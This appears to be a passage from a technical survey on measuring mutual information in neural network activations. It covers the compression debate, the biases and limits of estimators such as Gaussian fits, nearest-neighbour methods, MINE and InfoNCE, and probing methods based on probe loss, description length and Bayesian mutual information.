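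He concludes that the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation is more convincing than the evidence for one. Convolutional layers, for example, often keep nearly all the information that distinguishes the images in a dataset, yet the networks generalise well, so compression isn't necessary. Some networks compress and still overfit, which suggests that compression isn't sufficient either.

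The output layer may be an exception. Chelombiev and colleagues found that compression there correlated with test accuracy, while compression in the hidden layers did not. The likely reason is that as a classifier becomes more confident, its output for each class approaches a fixed vector, so its outputs occupy fewer bins. If the classifier is also accurate, the output then contains little information besides the label.

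A theoretical argument for a link survives in a weaker form. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, study the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average loss on new inputs and on its n training examples. They prove that, with high probability and apart from constants and slowly growing factors, the gap is at most about

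√((I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n).

I(X;T|Y) is the information that the activation carries about the input beyond what the label reveals. I(φ;S) is the information that the learned function φ, which maps inputs to activations, carries about the training set S.

The second term is needed because a network could otherwise store its training examples in φ and overfit badly while its activations carried little information about the inputs. An earlier conjecture by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used only I(X;T), and Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found a counterexample of this kind.

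The theorem shows that the gap is small if both terms are low, though Kawaguchi and colleagues stress that it can also be small when they are not. In their experiments with several architectures, estimates of the two terms predicted the gap well. But if a deterministic network gives every possible input its own activation, I(X;T|Y) equals H(X|Y), which is the same before and after training (11 bits for the 4,096 binary strings). In such a network, only the second term can explain why one set of weights generalises better than another.

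### Choosing a resolution

A resolution needs no further justification if it is part of the network in use, as it is in an 8-bit network or one that adds noise to its own activations. For an ordinary network, the best substitute is probably the amount of noise it can tolerate. Goldfeld and colleagues trained versions of their MNIST network with different noise levels and counted errors on 10,000 images.

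| Noise, β | Average number of errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |

Activation differences much smaller than 0.1 evidently aren't needed for this task, but the networks had adapted to the noise during training. To justify the same resolution for a network trained without noise, one would have to add noise to that network and check its accuracy.

Choosing the noise by tolerance also keeps the estimate from changing when the activations are rescaled. In the Gaussian example, multiplying the activation by 10 and dividing the next weights by 10 makes the network tolerate noise with ten times the standard deviation. The noise variance rises from 0.01 to 1, and the estimate stays at 3.33 bits. Making the estimate invariant to every invertible linear map would require measuring tolerance separately in each direction, since large changes in one direction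 may have little effect on the network's output while small changes in another have a strong effect.

A fixed choice such as 30 bins is not based on what a ReLU network can distinguish. It is especially misleading when comparing layers, epochs or architectures whose activations differ in scale. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalise identically, but have different mutual information estimates when the same noise is added.

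A classifier's accuracy can show that the resolution of an estimate is too coarse. Geiger cites an estimate by Fang and colleagues that the last layer of an MNIST classifier carried about 1 bit of information about the digit. But the classifier was 96.93 per cent accurate, and with ten equally common digits, Fano's inequality implies that the layer must carry at least 3.0 bits. So the added noise had probably hidden most of the information that the classifier was using.

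One can also calculate the estimate at many resolutions. Geiger illustrates this with 512 inputs in four equally common classes, whose activations form one cluster per class. Very small bins separate all the inputs and give 9 bits, while very large bins group them all together and give 0. Bins larger than the clusters but smaller than the gaps between them give about 2 bits. If the estimate stays near 2 bits over a wide range of bin widths, the four clusters are a property of the activations, not of a particular choice of bins. If a neuron's activations are smoothly distributed, the estimate instead keeps rising as the bins shrink, until they begin to separate individual inputs.

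## How well can mutual information be estimated from samples of activations?

Even when mutual information is finite, researchers have to estimate it from a sample of activations. Estimators are fairly reliable for pairs of single numbers, but for vectors with hundreds of coordinates they can be wrong by many bits unless the dependence has a simple form.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) explains why estimation gets harder as dimension grows. Even if the joint density is so smooth that dividing each coordinate's range into two parts captures its shape, two vectors of 10 coordinates each produce 2^20 cells, about a million, and an accurate estimate needs many samples per cell. Two vectors of 768 coordinates each produce 2^1,536 cells, so every practical estimator has to assume something about how the vectors depend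 on each other.

### Fitting a Gaussian

The simplest estimator assumes the two vectors are jointly Gaussian and computes mutual information from their sample canonical correlations r as −½ Σ ln(1 − r²).

Two independent vectors have canonical correlations of zero, but in a finite sample they are always slightly correlated by accident, and the formula counts every accidental correlation as information. If the vectors have p and q coordinates, the squared sample correlation between a coordinate of one and a coordinate of the other averages about 1/n for n samples. There are pq such pairs, so the squared canonical correlations add up to about pq/n. For small r, −ln(1 − r²) is close to r², which gives

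average estimate ≈ pq/(2n) nats.

For two independent 768-dimensional vectors and 100,000 samples, this is 768²/200,000, or about 2.9 nats. The table includes a small correction that matters when the number of samples is not much larger than the dimension.

| Samples | Average estimate for two independent 768-dimensional vectors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46 bits |
| 100,000 | 4.3 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.43 bits |

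Repeating the calculation on fresh data doesn't reveal the problem. With 100,000 samples, the standard deviation of the estimate is only about 0.005 nats, so every repeat gives nearly the same wrong answer.

For Gaussian data, the bias is about pq/(2n) whatever the true correlations are, so one can subtract it. In *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (2023), the fit returned 1.35 nats for two 25-dimensional Gaussian vectors when the true value was 1.29, and 1.87 nats for two 50-dimensional vectors when the true value was 1.62. Doubling both dimensions made the excess about four times as large, which is consistent with the formula.

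An informal calculation posted online compared GPT-2 Small with an untrained model of the same size, using a Gaussian fit to estimate mutual information from their residual streams (the 768-coordinate vectors to which each layer adds its output). The estimates looked surprisingly high at every layer. They fell as the sample grew but seemed to level off above zero, and the person who posted them couldn't tell whether the remainder was real.

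One way to check for bias from limited samples is to plot the estimate against 1/n, where n is the number of samples, and extend the line to 1/n = 0. If the estimate were 9.9 nats with 50,000 samples and 6.95 with 100,000, the limit would be 2 × 6.95 − 9.9 = 4.0 nats. The samples should also be independent, but neighbouring tokens in a text are not, so 100,000 tokens from a few long documents can produce a larger bias than the formula predicts.

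A positive limit would not be surprising here, because both models read the same text. If both are injective, as theory predicts, each model's state identifies the text so far, and the exact mutual information is the entropy of that text. The Gaussian limit would measure how strongly the two sets of activations are linearly related. Neither number would be evidence that training had preserved anything from the initial weights.

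Reducing the dimension first makes the bias much smaller. With 50 coordinates on each side and 100,000 samples, it is 0.0125 nats. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) combines dimension reduction with invertible transformations and Gaussian formulas to study models that process images and text. The paper presents the results as a proxy to track across layers, not as exact values. Dimension reduction can discard information, and the Gaussian formula can still be wrong for activations that are not Gaussian.

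### Counting neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger proposed an estimator in 2004 that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Piras, Peiris and colleagues (2023), in *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability*, describe it in the course of testing their own method. For N pairs (t, y), where y is the other variable, it works as follows:

1. For each pair, find its k nearest neighbours in the joint space, where k is a small number such as 3.
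2. Measure how far these neighbours extend in t and in y.
3. Count the samples within that distance in t, whatever their y, and call the number n_t. Count n_y in the same way.
4. Return Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − 1/k − average of (ψ(n_t) + ψ(n_y)).

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the estimate is roughly the average of ln (kN/(n_t n_y)). Suppose N is 10,000, and 300 samples are close to a given pair in t and 100 in y. If t and y were independent, about 300 × 100/10,000 = 3 samples would be close in both, so finding 3 suggests no dependence. If only 30 samples were close in t and 10 in y, the expected number close in both would be 0.03, and finding 3 would make this pair's term in the average about ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

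Because n_t and n_y are at least k, the estimate has a ceiling that grows with the logarithm of N. For k = 3 and N = 10,000 samples, the ceiling is 7.9 nats.

The method assumes that the density barely changes within each neighbourhood, which fails in high dimensions because even the nearest neighbours are far away. *Beyond Normal* tested it on pairs of vectors in which only two pairs of coordinates were related, each with a correlation of 0.8, and the other coordinates were noise. The true mutual information is 1.02 nats at any dimension. The estimate was about 70 per cent of this for two 5-dimensional vectors and 10 per cent for two 25-dimensional vectors, because the noise coordinates largely determine which samples count as neighbours. The method could likewise miss a concept that affects only a few directions in a layer.

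The estimator is also inaccurate with bootstrapping, a common way to get error bars by resampling the data with replacement. Duplicated points are at zero distance from each other, which looks like very fine structure. Piras and colleagues bootstrapped 200 samples from two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.6, and the average estimate was about four times too high.

### Fitting a mixture of Gaussians

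Piras and colleagues' own estimator, GMM-MI, approximates the joint density by a weighted sum of c Gaussian distributions:

p(t,y) = Σ w_i N(t, y | μ_i, Σ_i),

where w_i, μ_i and Σ_i are the weight, mean and covariance matrix of each component. The marginal densities p(t) and p(y) follow from the same parameters, so they are always consistent with the joint density. To choose c, the algorithm adds components until the fit to held-out data stops improving. It then refits the mixture to bootstrapped samples and calculates each mixture's mutual information by averaging ln (p(t,y)/(p(t)p(y))) over random draws. The spread of the results provides an error bar. Duplicates do little harm here, because a smooth mixture cannot follow them closely.

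In the tests where the true mutual information was known, each variable was a single number. With 200 to 20,000 samples, the average error was well below the reported uncertainty, which shrank in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. The estimates remained accurate when an invertible nonlinear function was applied to one variable.

Piras and colleagues also applied GMM-MI to a network that compresses pictures of simple objects into six numbers, using 48,000 pictures held out of training. The objects varied in six known properties, such as shape, scale and wall colour. Most of the numbers carried information about only one property, but two carried information about both shape and scale. The mutual information between these two was 0.04 ± 0.01 nats, while for every other pair it was less than 0.0001 nats. The network adds noise to its compressed numbers, so the mutual information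 between them is finite even if they are closely related.

The Gaussian mixture in GMM-MI has too many parameters for whole layers. A single component for two 768-dimensional vectors needs a covariance matrix with 1.18 million separate entries. GMM-MI therefore suits single neurons or short summaries of a layer. The mutual information values estimated for these need not add up to the information in the whole layer.

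### Training a network to recognise real pairs

Neural estimators train a separate network, the critic, to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to shuffled ones. For any critic f(t,y) whose averages are finite,

I(T;Y) ≥ average over real pairs of f − ln (average over shuffled pairs of e^f).

The bound holds because the right-hand side equals I(T;Y) − D(P‖R), and a divergence is never negative. Here P is the true distribution of real pairs, and R is a model of it, obtained by multiplying the density of shuffled pairs by e^f and rescaling the result to integrate to one. The two sides are equal when f is the logarithm of p(t,y)/(p(t)p(y)), plus any constant. MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the critic to maximise the right-hand side.

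InfoNCE uses a different formula. In each batch of K real pairs, it scores every activation against every y and returns

Î = average over i of ln ( e^f(t_i,y_i) / ((1/K) Σ_j e^f(t_i,y_j)) ).

The sum over j includes the real pair, so the fraction cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed ln K. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) derives the same limit by treating the critic as a classifier that picks each activation's true partner from K candidates. InfoNCE equals ln K minus the classifier's cross-entropy, and the cross-entropy is never negative.

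With a batch of 1,024, the InfoNCE estimate is at most 10 bits. Raising this limit by one bit requires doubling the batch, which quadruples the number of scores. A limit of 20 bits requires a batch of about a million and about a trillion scores per batch. The limit doesn't matter for a concept with 16 possible values, since an activation can carry at most 4 bits about it. But it rules out InfoNCE for measuring how much an activation reveals about a long text.

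### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that the problem is not confined to InfoNCE. Let B be any rule that turns N independent samples into a number. Suppose that, for every possible joint distribution, B is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and any N ≥ 50, with probability at least 0.96,

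B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats.

With 100,000 samples the limit is 28 nats, or 40 bits. Guaranteeing a lower bound of 200 bits would take about 10^29 samples.

The argument resembles the birthday problem. Suppose 1,000 samples are all different. If they came from a list of 50 million equally likely items, the chance of any repeat would be about 1 per cent, so the sample is consistent with such a list. The list has an entropy of 17.7 nats. A rule that is reliable for every distribution must therefore usually return no more than 17.7 nats when given 1,000 different items, even if they come from a source with far higher entropy. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to estimates of mutual information. The limit also holds for continuous variables, because their mutual information is the highest value that any binning can give.

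The theorem applies only to lower bounds that must hold for every distribution. An estimator can return hundreds of bits if it assumes a particular form for the data, as a Gaussian fit does, or if it offers no guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator without a guarantee. It trains one model to predict Y without T and another to predict Y from T, then subtracts the second model's cross-entropy from the first's. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low.

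They compared it with neural lower bounds on two 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, using fresh batches of 128 samples in each of 3,000 training steps. The values are in nats.

| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of cross-entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 18.4 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| 106.3 | 34.6 | 4.85 | 104.2 |

This comparison overstates the accuracy of all the methods, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each one to come as close as possible to the known mutual information. The models in the last column had the further advantage of being Gaussian, like the data, although a version with the wrong distribution did almost as well.

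They then applied the method to text and estimated 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled pairs, they got −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the estimates can be wrong by at least a couple of bits.

### Variance and self-consistency

MINE has no fixed ceiling, but its estimates become erratic when mutual information is high. The cause is the average of e^f over shuffled pairs. A few shuffled pairs that happen to look real have enormous values of e^f, and a sample usually contains too many or too few of them. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that with the best possible critic and a large number n of shuffled pairs, the variance of the estimate is at least about

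(e^I − 1)/n,

where I is the true mutual information in nats. At 10 nats, reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 takes at least 2.2 million shuffled pairs, and each further nat multiplies this number by 2.7.

InfoNCE makes the opposite trade-off. In experiments with optimal critics, *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) found that its estimates varied little, but once they reached the ceiling, the error grew with the true value. Song and Ermon's alternative, SMILE, limits how much any one shuffled pair can contribute to the average. This greatly reduces the variance but no longer guarantees a lower bound. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) reports that a more recent modification, InfoNCE-anchor, behaves for large batches like a family of bounds ranging from MINE's to a looser one.

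Song and Ermon also devised tests for real data, where the true value is unknown. They used pairs consisting of an image from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and the top rows of the same image, and checked three properties:

- The estimate should be zero when no rows are visible, and should not fall as more rows appear.
- Giving the estimator two copies of the image, together with the visible rows and a smaller part of the same rows, should not change the estimate.
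- Two independent images, each with its own visible rows, should give twice the estimate for one.

None of the estimators passed all three tests. MINE, InfoNCE and SMILE failed the doubling test except when very few rows were visible. With many rows, two images gave about the same estimate as one. A method that uses generative models to learn the densities directly gave estimates that doubled almost perfectly, but it failed the other two tests. *DEMI* (2020) repeated the tests on MNIST and found that most neural estimators did well on the first two tests, except for the version of SMILE that doesn't limit the contributions of shuffled pairs.

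Saturation is a likely reason the estimates failed to double. An image determines its own top rows, so the true mutual information between them is the entropy of those rows, which is probably far above the highest value these estimators can reach. Saturation can also make a ranking of layers fail, because two layers with very different amounts of information will look the same if both amounts exceed that limit.

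### Benchmarks with known answers

*Beyond Normal* tested estimators on 40 tasks where the true mutual information was known. Many of the tasks were created by applying invertible maps, such as the spiral twist, to simpler distributions. The variables had up to 25 coordinates each and shared up to 2 nats of information, and each estimator used 10,000 samples.

No estimator was accurate in every case. The Gaussian fit did surprisingly well even on mildly transformed Gaussians, but failed when correlations did not capture the dependence. Histogram estimators were not viable once the two variables had four or more coordinates in total. Neural estimators were better than nearest-neighbour estimators at finding a few related coordinates among many irrelevant ones. All the methods had trouble with Student distributions, which produce extreme values much more often than Gaussians do. Shortening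 the tails with an invertible map helped, but not enough to match the results on comparable Gaussians.

Activations in language models have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so success at 25 dimensions isn't very reassuring. But high dimension alone doesn't make accurate estimation hopeless. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) built datasets of images and sentence embeddings with known mutual information. When 16 independent sources contributed to the shared information, every neural estimator became inaccurate on Gaussian data, but some remained accurate on the images and sentence embeddings. Whether an estimator does well or badly on Gaussian data is thus a poor guide to how it will do on other data.

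Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in the most recent comparison, *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. They tested nearest-neighbour methods, neural lower bounds and MINDE, which uses a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, to learn how noise gradually changes real and shuffled pairs. Each class systematically beat the others on some tasks, so they dispute the impression given by earlier evaluations that estimators that need more computation are always better. They trace failures to several sources besides dimension, including numerical instability and sensitivity to small amounts of added noise.

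Estimates from samples can also be inaccurate when activations are discrete. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) estimated the entropy of random binary vectors by counting how often each vector appeared among 1,000 samples. The estimate fell below the true entropy at about 8 neurons and levelled off at log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, while the true entropy kept growing with the number of neurons.

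### Looking for a low-dimensional dependence

A stronger assumption can make it practical to estimate mutual information for many neurons. In neuroscience, *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) assumes that neurons respond independently once the stimulus is known. An analyst then needs only the response distribution of each neuron, not of every combination, and a modest number of samples is enough in a model where the true mutual information is known. Artificial neurons, however, would usually not be independent given a concept. For example, two neurons may respond to the same background in pictures of dogs, and so remain dependent even once we know that the picture shows a dog.

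Abdelaleem and colleagues assume instead that the dependence lies in a few dimensions, even if the data have many. Their critic compresses each vector into a short list of numbers and scores the pair by the dot product of the two lists. To test it, they generated two sets of 10 hidden variables with exactly 4 bits of mutual information between them, then passed each set through a fixed random network to produce a vector of 500 coordinates.

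Training for too long makes the critic memorise individual pairs. The estimate on training data keeps rising and will pass the true value if training isn't stopped, while the estimate on held-out data rises and then collapses. The "max-test" rule reports the training estimate from the point when the held-out estimate is highest. The recommended procedure then splits the data into 2 parts, 3 parts and so on up to 10, repeats the estimate on each part and extrapolates to unlimited data. If the estimates don't follow a line, it reports failure.

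With 256 samples, this procedure gave 4.12 ± 0.23 bits, close to the true value despite the vectors having 500 coordinates. With 16,384 samples, it gave 3.71 ± 0.12 bits, which has a narrower error bar but is further from the true value. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute this to a fixed batch size that prevents the critic from learning fine details. In a test with pairs of distorted MNIST images that shared only the digit, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of 3.32.

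Reporting the training estimate is debatable. The estimate is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if the critic is chosen independently of the data used to evaluate it, and the training estimate doesn't meet that condition. Abdelaleem and colleagues reply that held-out estimates were consistently too low in their experiments and that their procedure never significantly overestimated. However, this depends on choosing the right estimator. When the true mutual information was 8 bits, SMILE greatly overestimated it even with the stopping rule, and InfoNCE levelled off at 7 bits, the maximum for its batch size of 128.

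SMILE tracked the true value at 8 bits when it used a probabilistic critic. This critic represents each input by a small cloud of points instead of a single point, and is penalised for making the clouds too narrow. This makes it harder for the critic to memorise individual pairs.

The number of hidden dimensions matters most. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden dimensions, their estimate was still well below 4 bits with about 100,000 samples. With 500 dimensions, they could not recover a meaningful amount. A low estimate for a layer can therefore mean that the layer shares little information with the other variable, or that it shares a lot through many weak dependencies.

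### Averaging over random projections

Sliced mutual information avoids high-dimensional estimation altogether. It projects each vector onto a random direction, estimates the mutual information between the two resulting numbers, and averages over many pairs of directions:

SI(T;Y) = average over θ and φ of I(θ·T; φ·Y).

Each term involves only two numbers, so nearest-neighbour methods estimate it well. The average cannot exceed the true mutual information between the vectors, by the data-processing inequality, but it is a different quantity. *Curse of Slicing* (2025) argues that it is misleading because it increases with redundancy and tends to zero as dimension grows.

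The effect is easy to calculate for Gaussian vectors. Suppose T and Y each have 768 coordinates, and related coordinates have a correlation of 0.9.

| How T and Y are related | Mutual information | Sliced mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One related pair, copied into all 768 coordinates | 1.20 bits | 1.20 bits |
| One related pair, and 767 coordinates of independent noise on each side | 1.20 bits | 0.000001 bits |
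| 768 separate related pairs | 920 bits | 0.0008 bits |

A random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any coordinate axis, so projecting onto it almost always loses the signal from a single informative neuron. In the last row, the two random directions mostly give different mixtures of coordinates, which are almost unrelated. Copying one number into every coordinate adds no information, but it makes that number show up in every random projection.

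*Curse of Slicing* gives an example in which adding linear structure raises both the mutual information and the linear correlation but lowers the sliced mutual information. This is a counterexample to the claim, which some researchers had used to defend sliced mutual information, that it favours information a linear method can extract.

### Checks for a credible estimate

Shuffling the pairs makes the true mutual information zero, so any other value an estimator returns is error. This check would expose the 4.3 bits that a Gaussian fit finds between independent 768-dimensional vectors. When the samples are tokens, it is better to pair whole texts with other texts than to shuffle individual tokens, because shuffling tokens removes the dependence between neighbours that can inflate the original estimate. The check cannot detect a ceiling on the estimates, because InfoNCE with a tiny batch has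 a low ceiling but still returns roughly zero on shuffled data.

Repeating the estimate on a half, a quarter and an eighth of the data shows whether it has converged. If the estimate keeps falling as samples are added, that suggests a bias like that of the Gaussian fit. If it rises by a constant amount each time the sample size doubles, that suggests it is limited by the logarithm of the sample size. With InfoNCE, one should also vary the batch size.

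A synthetic test should match the real problem in dimension, sample size and approximate amount of information. For a layer of 768 neurons, one could encode a known number of bits in a few directions, then spread them over more directions to see when the estimator begins to miss them. The test is more realistic if the synthetic vectors have the same covariance as the real activations, but an estimator that passes it may still fail on the activations.

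Finally, an invertible transformation of the activations should leave the estimate roughly unchanged. Rotating or rescaling them is a useful test for nearest-neighbour methods, but invertible linear transformations never change the estimate from a Gaussian fit, so testing it requires a nonlinear one. For two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9, cubing one of them reduces the Gaussian estimate from 1.20 to 0.48 bits, although the true value remains 1.20. An estimator can also pass this test because it is already at the largest value it can return, so stability should count as evidence only when the estimate is well below that limit.

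## How much information do activations carry about a concept?

A probe that predicts a concept C from activations T gives a lower bound on the mutual information I(C;T). But when the activations determine the input, I(C;T) equals the mutual information between C and the input, so researchers have proposed other measures of how easily a probe can extract the information.

### The bound from a probe's loss

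A probe's cross-entropy is at least H(C|T), so if H(C) is known,

I(C;T) ≥ H(C) − cross-entropy.

Suppose a concept is present in half of the inputs, so H(C) is 1 bit, and a probe is right 90 per cent of the time. If the probe always gives its answer a probability of 0.9, its cross-entropy is 0.47 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about the concept. If it always gives its answer a probability of 0.999, each mistake has a loss of about 10 bits, the cross-entropy rises to almost 1 bit, and the bound falls to 0.002 bits, even though the probe's accuracy and the activations haven't changed. Correcting an overconfident probe's probabilities on separate data therefore raises the bound.

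Training on too little data makes the bound looser but still valid. The bound can be false if there are too few test examples, because the inequality holds for the average loss over the true distribution, and the average over n test examples can fall below that by chance. The standard error of the test average is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the loss.

Marathi had the least data of the languages in the experiment by Pimentel and colleagues. On 412 test words, BERT's vectors appeared to carry 0.14 bits more information about the part of speech than fastText's. If the difference in loss between the two probes had a standard deviation of 2 bits from word to word, the standard error of that 0.14-bit estimate would be 0.10 bits. The real uncertainty would probably be larger, since words in the same sentence aren't independent.

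Choosing the probe with the lowest test loss also biases the bound upwards, because it favours probes that do well on the test data by chance. Choosing the probe on separate validation data avoids this. Estimating H(C) from label counts biases the bound downwards, because the estimate is too low on average by about (K − 1)/(2n) nats for K labels and n examples. With 16 tags and 1,000 words, this is only 0.01 bits.

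### Concepts with continuous values

Some concepts, such as the brightness of an image, take continuous values. Researchers usually score a probe for such a concept by R², the share of the concept's variance that the probe's predictions explain. If the concept is Gaussian, R² also gives a bound on mutual information.

Let σ² be the variance of C and f(T) the probe's prediction. The prediction error, C − f(T), has an average square of (1 − R²)σ². For someone who knows T, subtracting f(T) only shifts C, so

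h(C|T) = h(C − f(T) | T) ≤ h(C − f(T)) ≤ ½ log (2πe(1 − R²)σ²).

The middle step holds because ignoring T cannot reduce uncertainty. The last holds because a Gaussian has the largest differential entropy of any distribution with a given variance. Subtracting this from h(C) = ½ log (2πeσ²) gives

I(C;T) ≥ ½ log (1/(1 − R²)).

Activations carry at least 0.5 bits of information about a concept if a probe predicts it from them with an R² of 0.5, at least 1.66 bits if R² is 0.9, and at least 3.32 bits if R² is 0.99. The probe can be linear or nonlinear, but R² has to be measured on data that wasn't used to train the probe.

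The bound can fail if the concept isn't Gaussian. A probe for a yes-or-no concept coded as 1 and −1 can reach an R² of 0.99, even though the activations carry at most 1 bit about it. For a uniformly distributed concept, h(C) is 0.25 bits lower than for a Gaussian with the same variance, so the bound is also 0.25 bits lower. One can also make the concept's distribution Gaussian by applying an invertible function, which doesn't change I(C;T), and then measure R² on the transformed values.

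### The sentence already contains the information

By the data-processing inequality, BERT's vectors carry no more information about syntax than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues showed that they also carry no less, on the assumption that BERT never gives two words in context the same vector. A vector then identifies the sentence S that produced it, so S is a function of T, and the inequality applies in both directions:

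I(C;S) ≥ I(C;T) ≥ I(C;S).

They justify the assumption by arguing informally that two sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same vector, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar result for decoder-only transformers, but BERT is not decoder-only.

This holds with or without training, so if the probes were perfect, we would learn only facts about language, such as how much the rest of a sentence helps determine a word's part of speech.

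In practice, Pimentel and colleagues had imperfect probes. Besides parts of speech, they tested dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. The table shows their estimates of I(C;T) in bits for four of the eleven languages.

| Language | Training words | Part of speech, BERT | Part of speech, fastText | Dependency label, BERT | Dependency label, fastText |
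|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 2.71 | 2.44 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.38 | 3.22 | 4.03 | 3.48 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 2.83 | 2.78 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 2.57 | 2.68 | 2.61 | 2.55 |

For dependency labels, the estimate was higher for BERT than for fastText in all eleven languages. The gain was largest in English, at 12 per cent of the label entropy, and below 5 per cent in five languages. Each gain is the difference between two lower bounds, so it is too low if the BERT probe has the larger error and too high if the fastText probe does.

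Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, because it gives the tightest bound on mutual information. This contradicted the usual advice, which was to use simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang had proposed a control task in 2019 that gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can only succeed by memorising words. They recommended probes that do much better on the real task than on the control. Pimentel and colleagues replied that this criterion penalises memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language, and that for mutual information there is no difference between learning the task and finding the information.

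Their conclusion is correct if the goal is to estimate I(C;T). But by their theorem, a better probe's estimate approaches a value that is the same for every injective representation of the sentence. They accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and suggest that future research define ease of extraction rigorously.

### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use the length of a message to measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a dataset, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, using a probe to predict them from the activations. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message also has to include the bits he needs to reconstruct it.

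One method, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

L = n₁ log₂ K + the sum, over later blocks, of the loss in bits of a probe trained on all earlier blocks,

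where n₁ is the size of the first block. If a probe learns the task from few examples, its loss falls early and the message is short.

The other method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α over weights, and training produces a new distribution β. The code's length is D(β‖α) plus the average total loss. Weights that can vary without affecting the predictions need less precision, so they take fewer bits to send.

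Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, a language model in which layer 0 depends only on the word itself and layers 1 and 2 also depend on its context. The labels were parts of speech for 950,028 English words. The table shows the online code's results in thousands of bits (kbits).

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control task | Code length, real tags | Code length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
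| 0 | 93.7 per cent | 96.3 per cent | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 per cent | 91.9 per cent | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 per cent | 89.4 per cent | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real tags, because a word's random label is fixed while its real tag can change with context. But the message encoding the random labels was nearly twice as long. The variational code gave similar lengths. It also removed unneeded neurons from the probe, which started with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. When probing layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 neurons in these hidden layers for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random labels.

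Description length can also distinguish a trained network from a random one. On a larger dataset, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. Accuracy at predicting part-of-speech tags from layer 1 fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but the online code for the tags grew from 192 to 294 kbits. If both networks are injective, their activations have the same mutual information with the tags.

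Code lengths are hard to compare across datasets because they depend on the amount of data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, point out that code length grows without limit as the dataset grows. Dividing by the number of labels prevents this, but the part that comes from learning the probe then shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, leaving only the loss of the fully trained probe.

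### Information for a learner with limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell instead fix the number of labelled examples that a learner has seen. The learner starts with a prior over the weights of its probe and updates it on a dataset d. Bayesian mutual information is the amount by which the activations then reduce its loss on new examples:

I(T→C | d) = H(C | d) − H(C | T, d).

Both terms are cross-entropies that evaluate the learner's predictions on examples from the true distribution, so the measure can be negative. Suppose a neuron and a yes-or-no concept are independent, and each is on half the time. A learner with no data wrongly assigns probability 2/3 to their agreeing. Its loss in predicting the concept is 1 bit without the neuron and 1.085 bits with it, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits, while the true mutual information is zero.

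Processing the activations can raise Bayesian mutual information, for example by making the concept learnable from fewer examples. With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information converges to ordinary mutual information if the probe can represent the true relation between the activations and the concept. Otherwise, it converges to the highest value the probe's architecture can achieve.

Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to a full collection of annotated sentences. In English, probes on random word vectors needed far more data than probes on fastText vectors but eventually nearly matched them, as expected if both kinds of vector identify the word. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, made the most information available in English. With very little data, probes on vectors from BERT and similar models overfitted, so these vectors had negative information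 about dependency labels, while fastText vectors had positive information.

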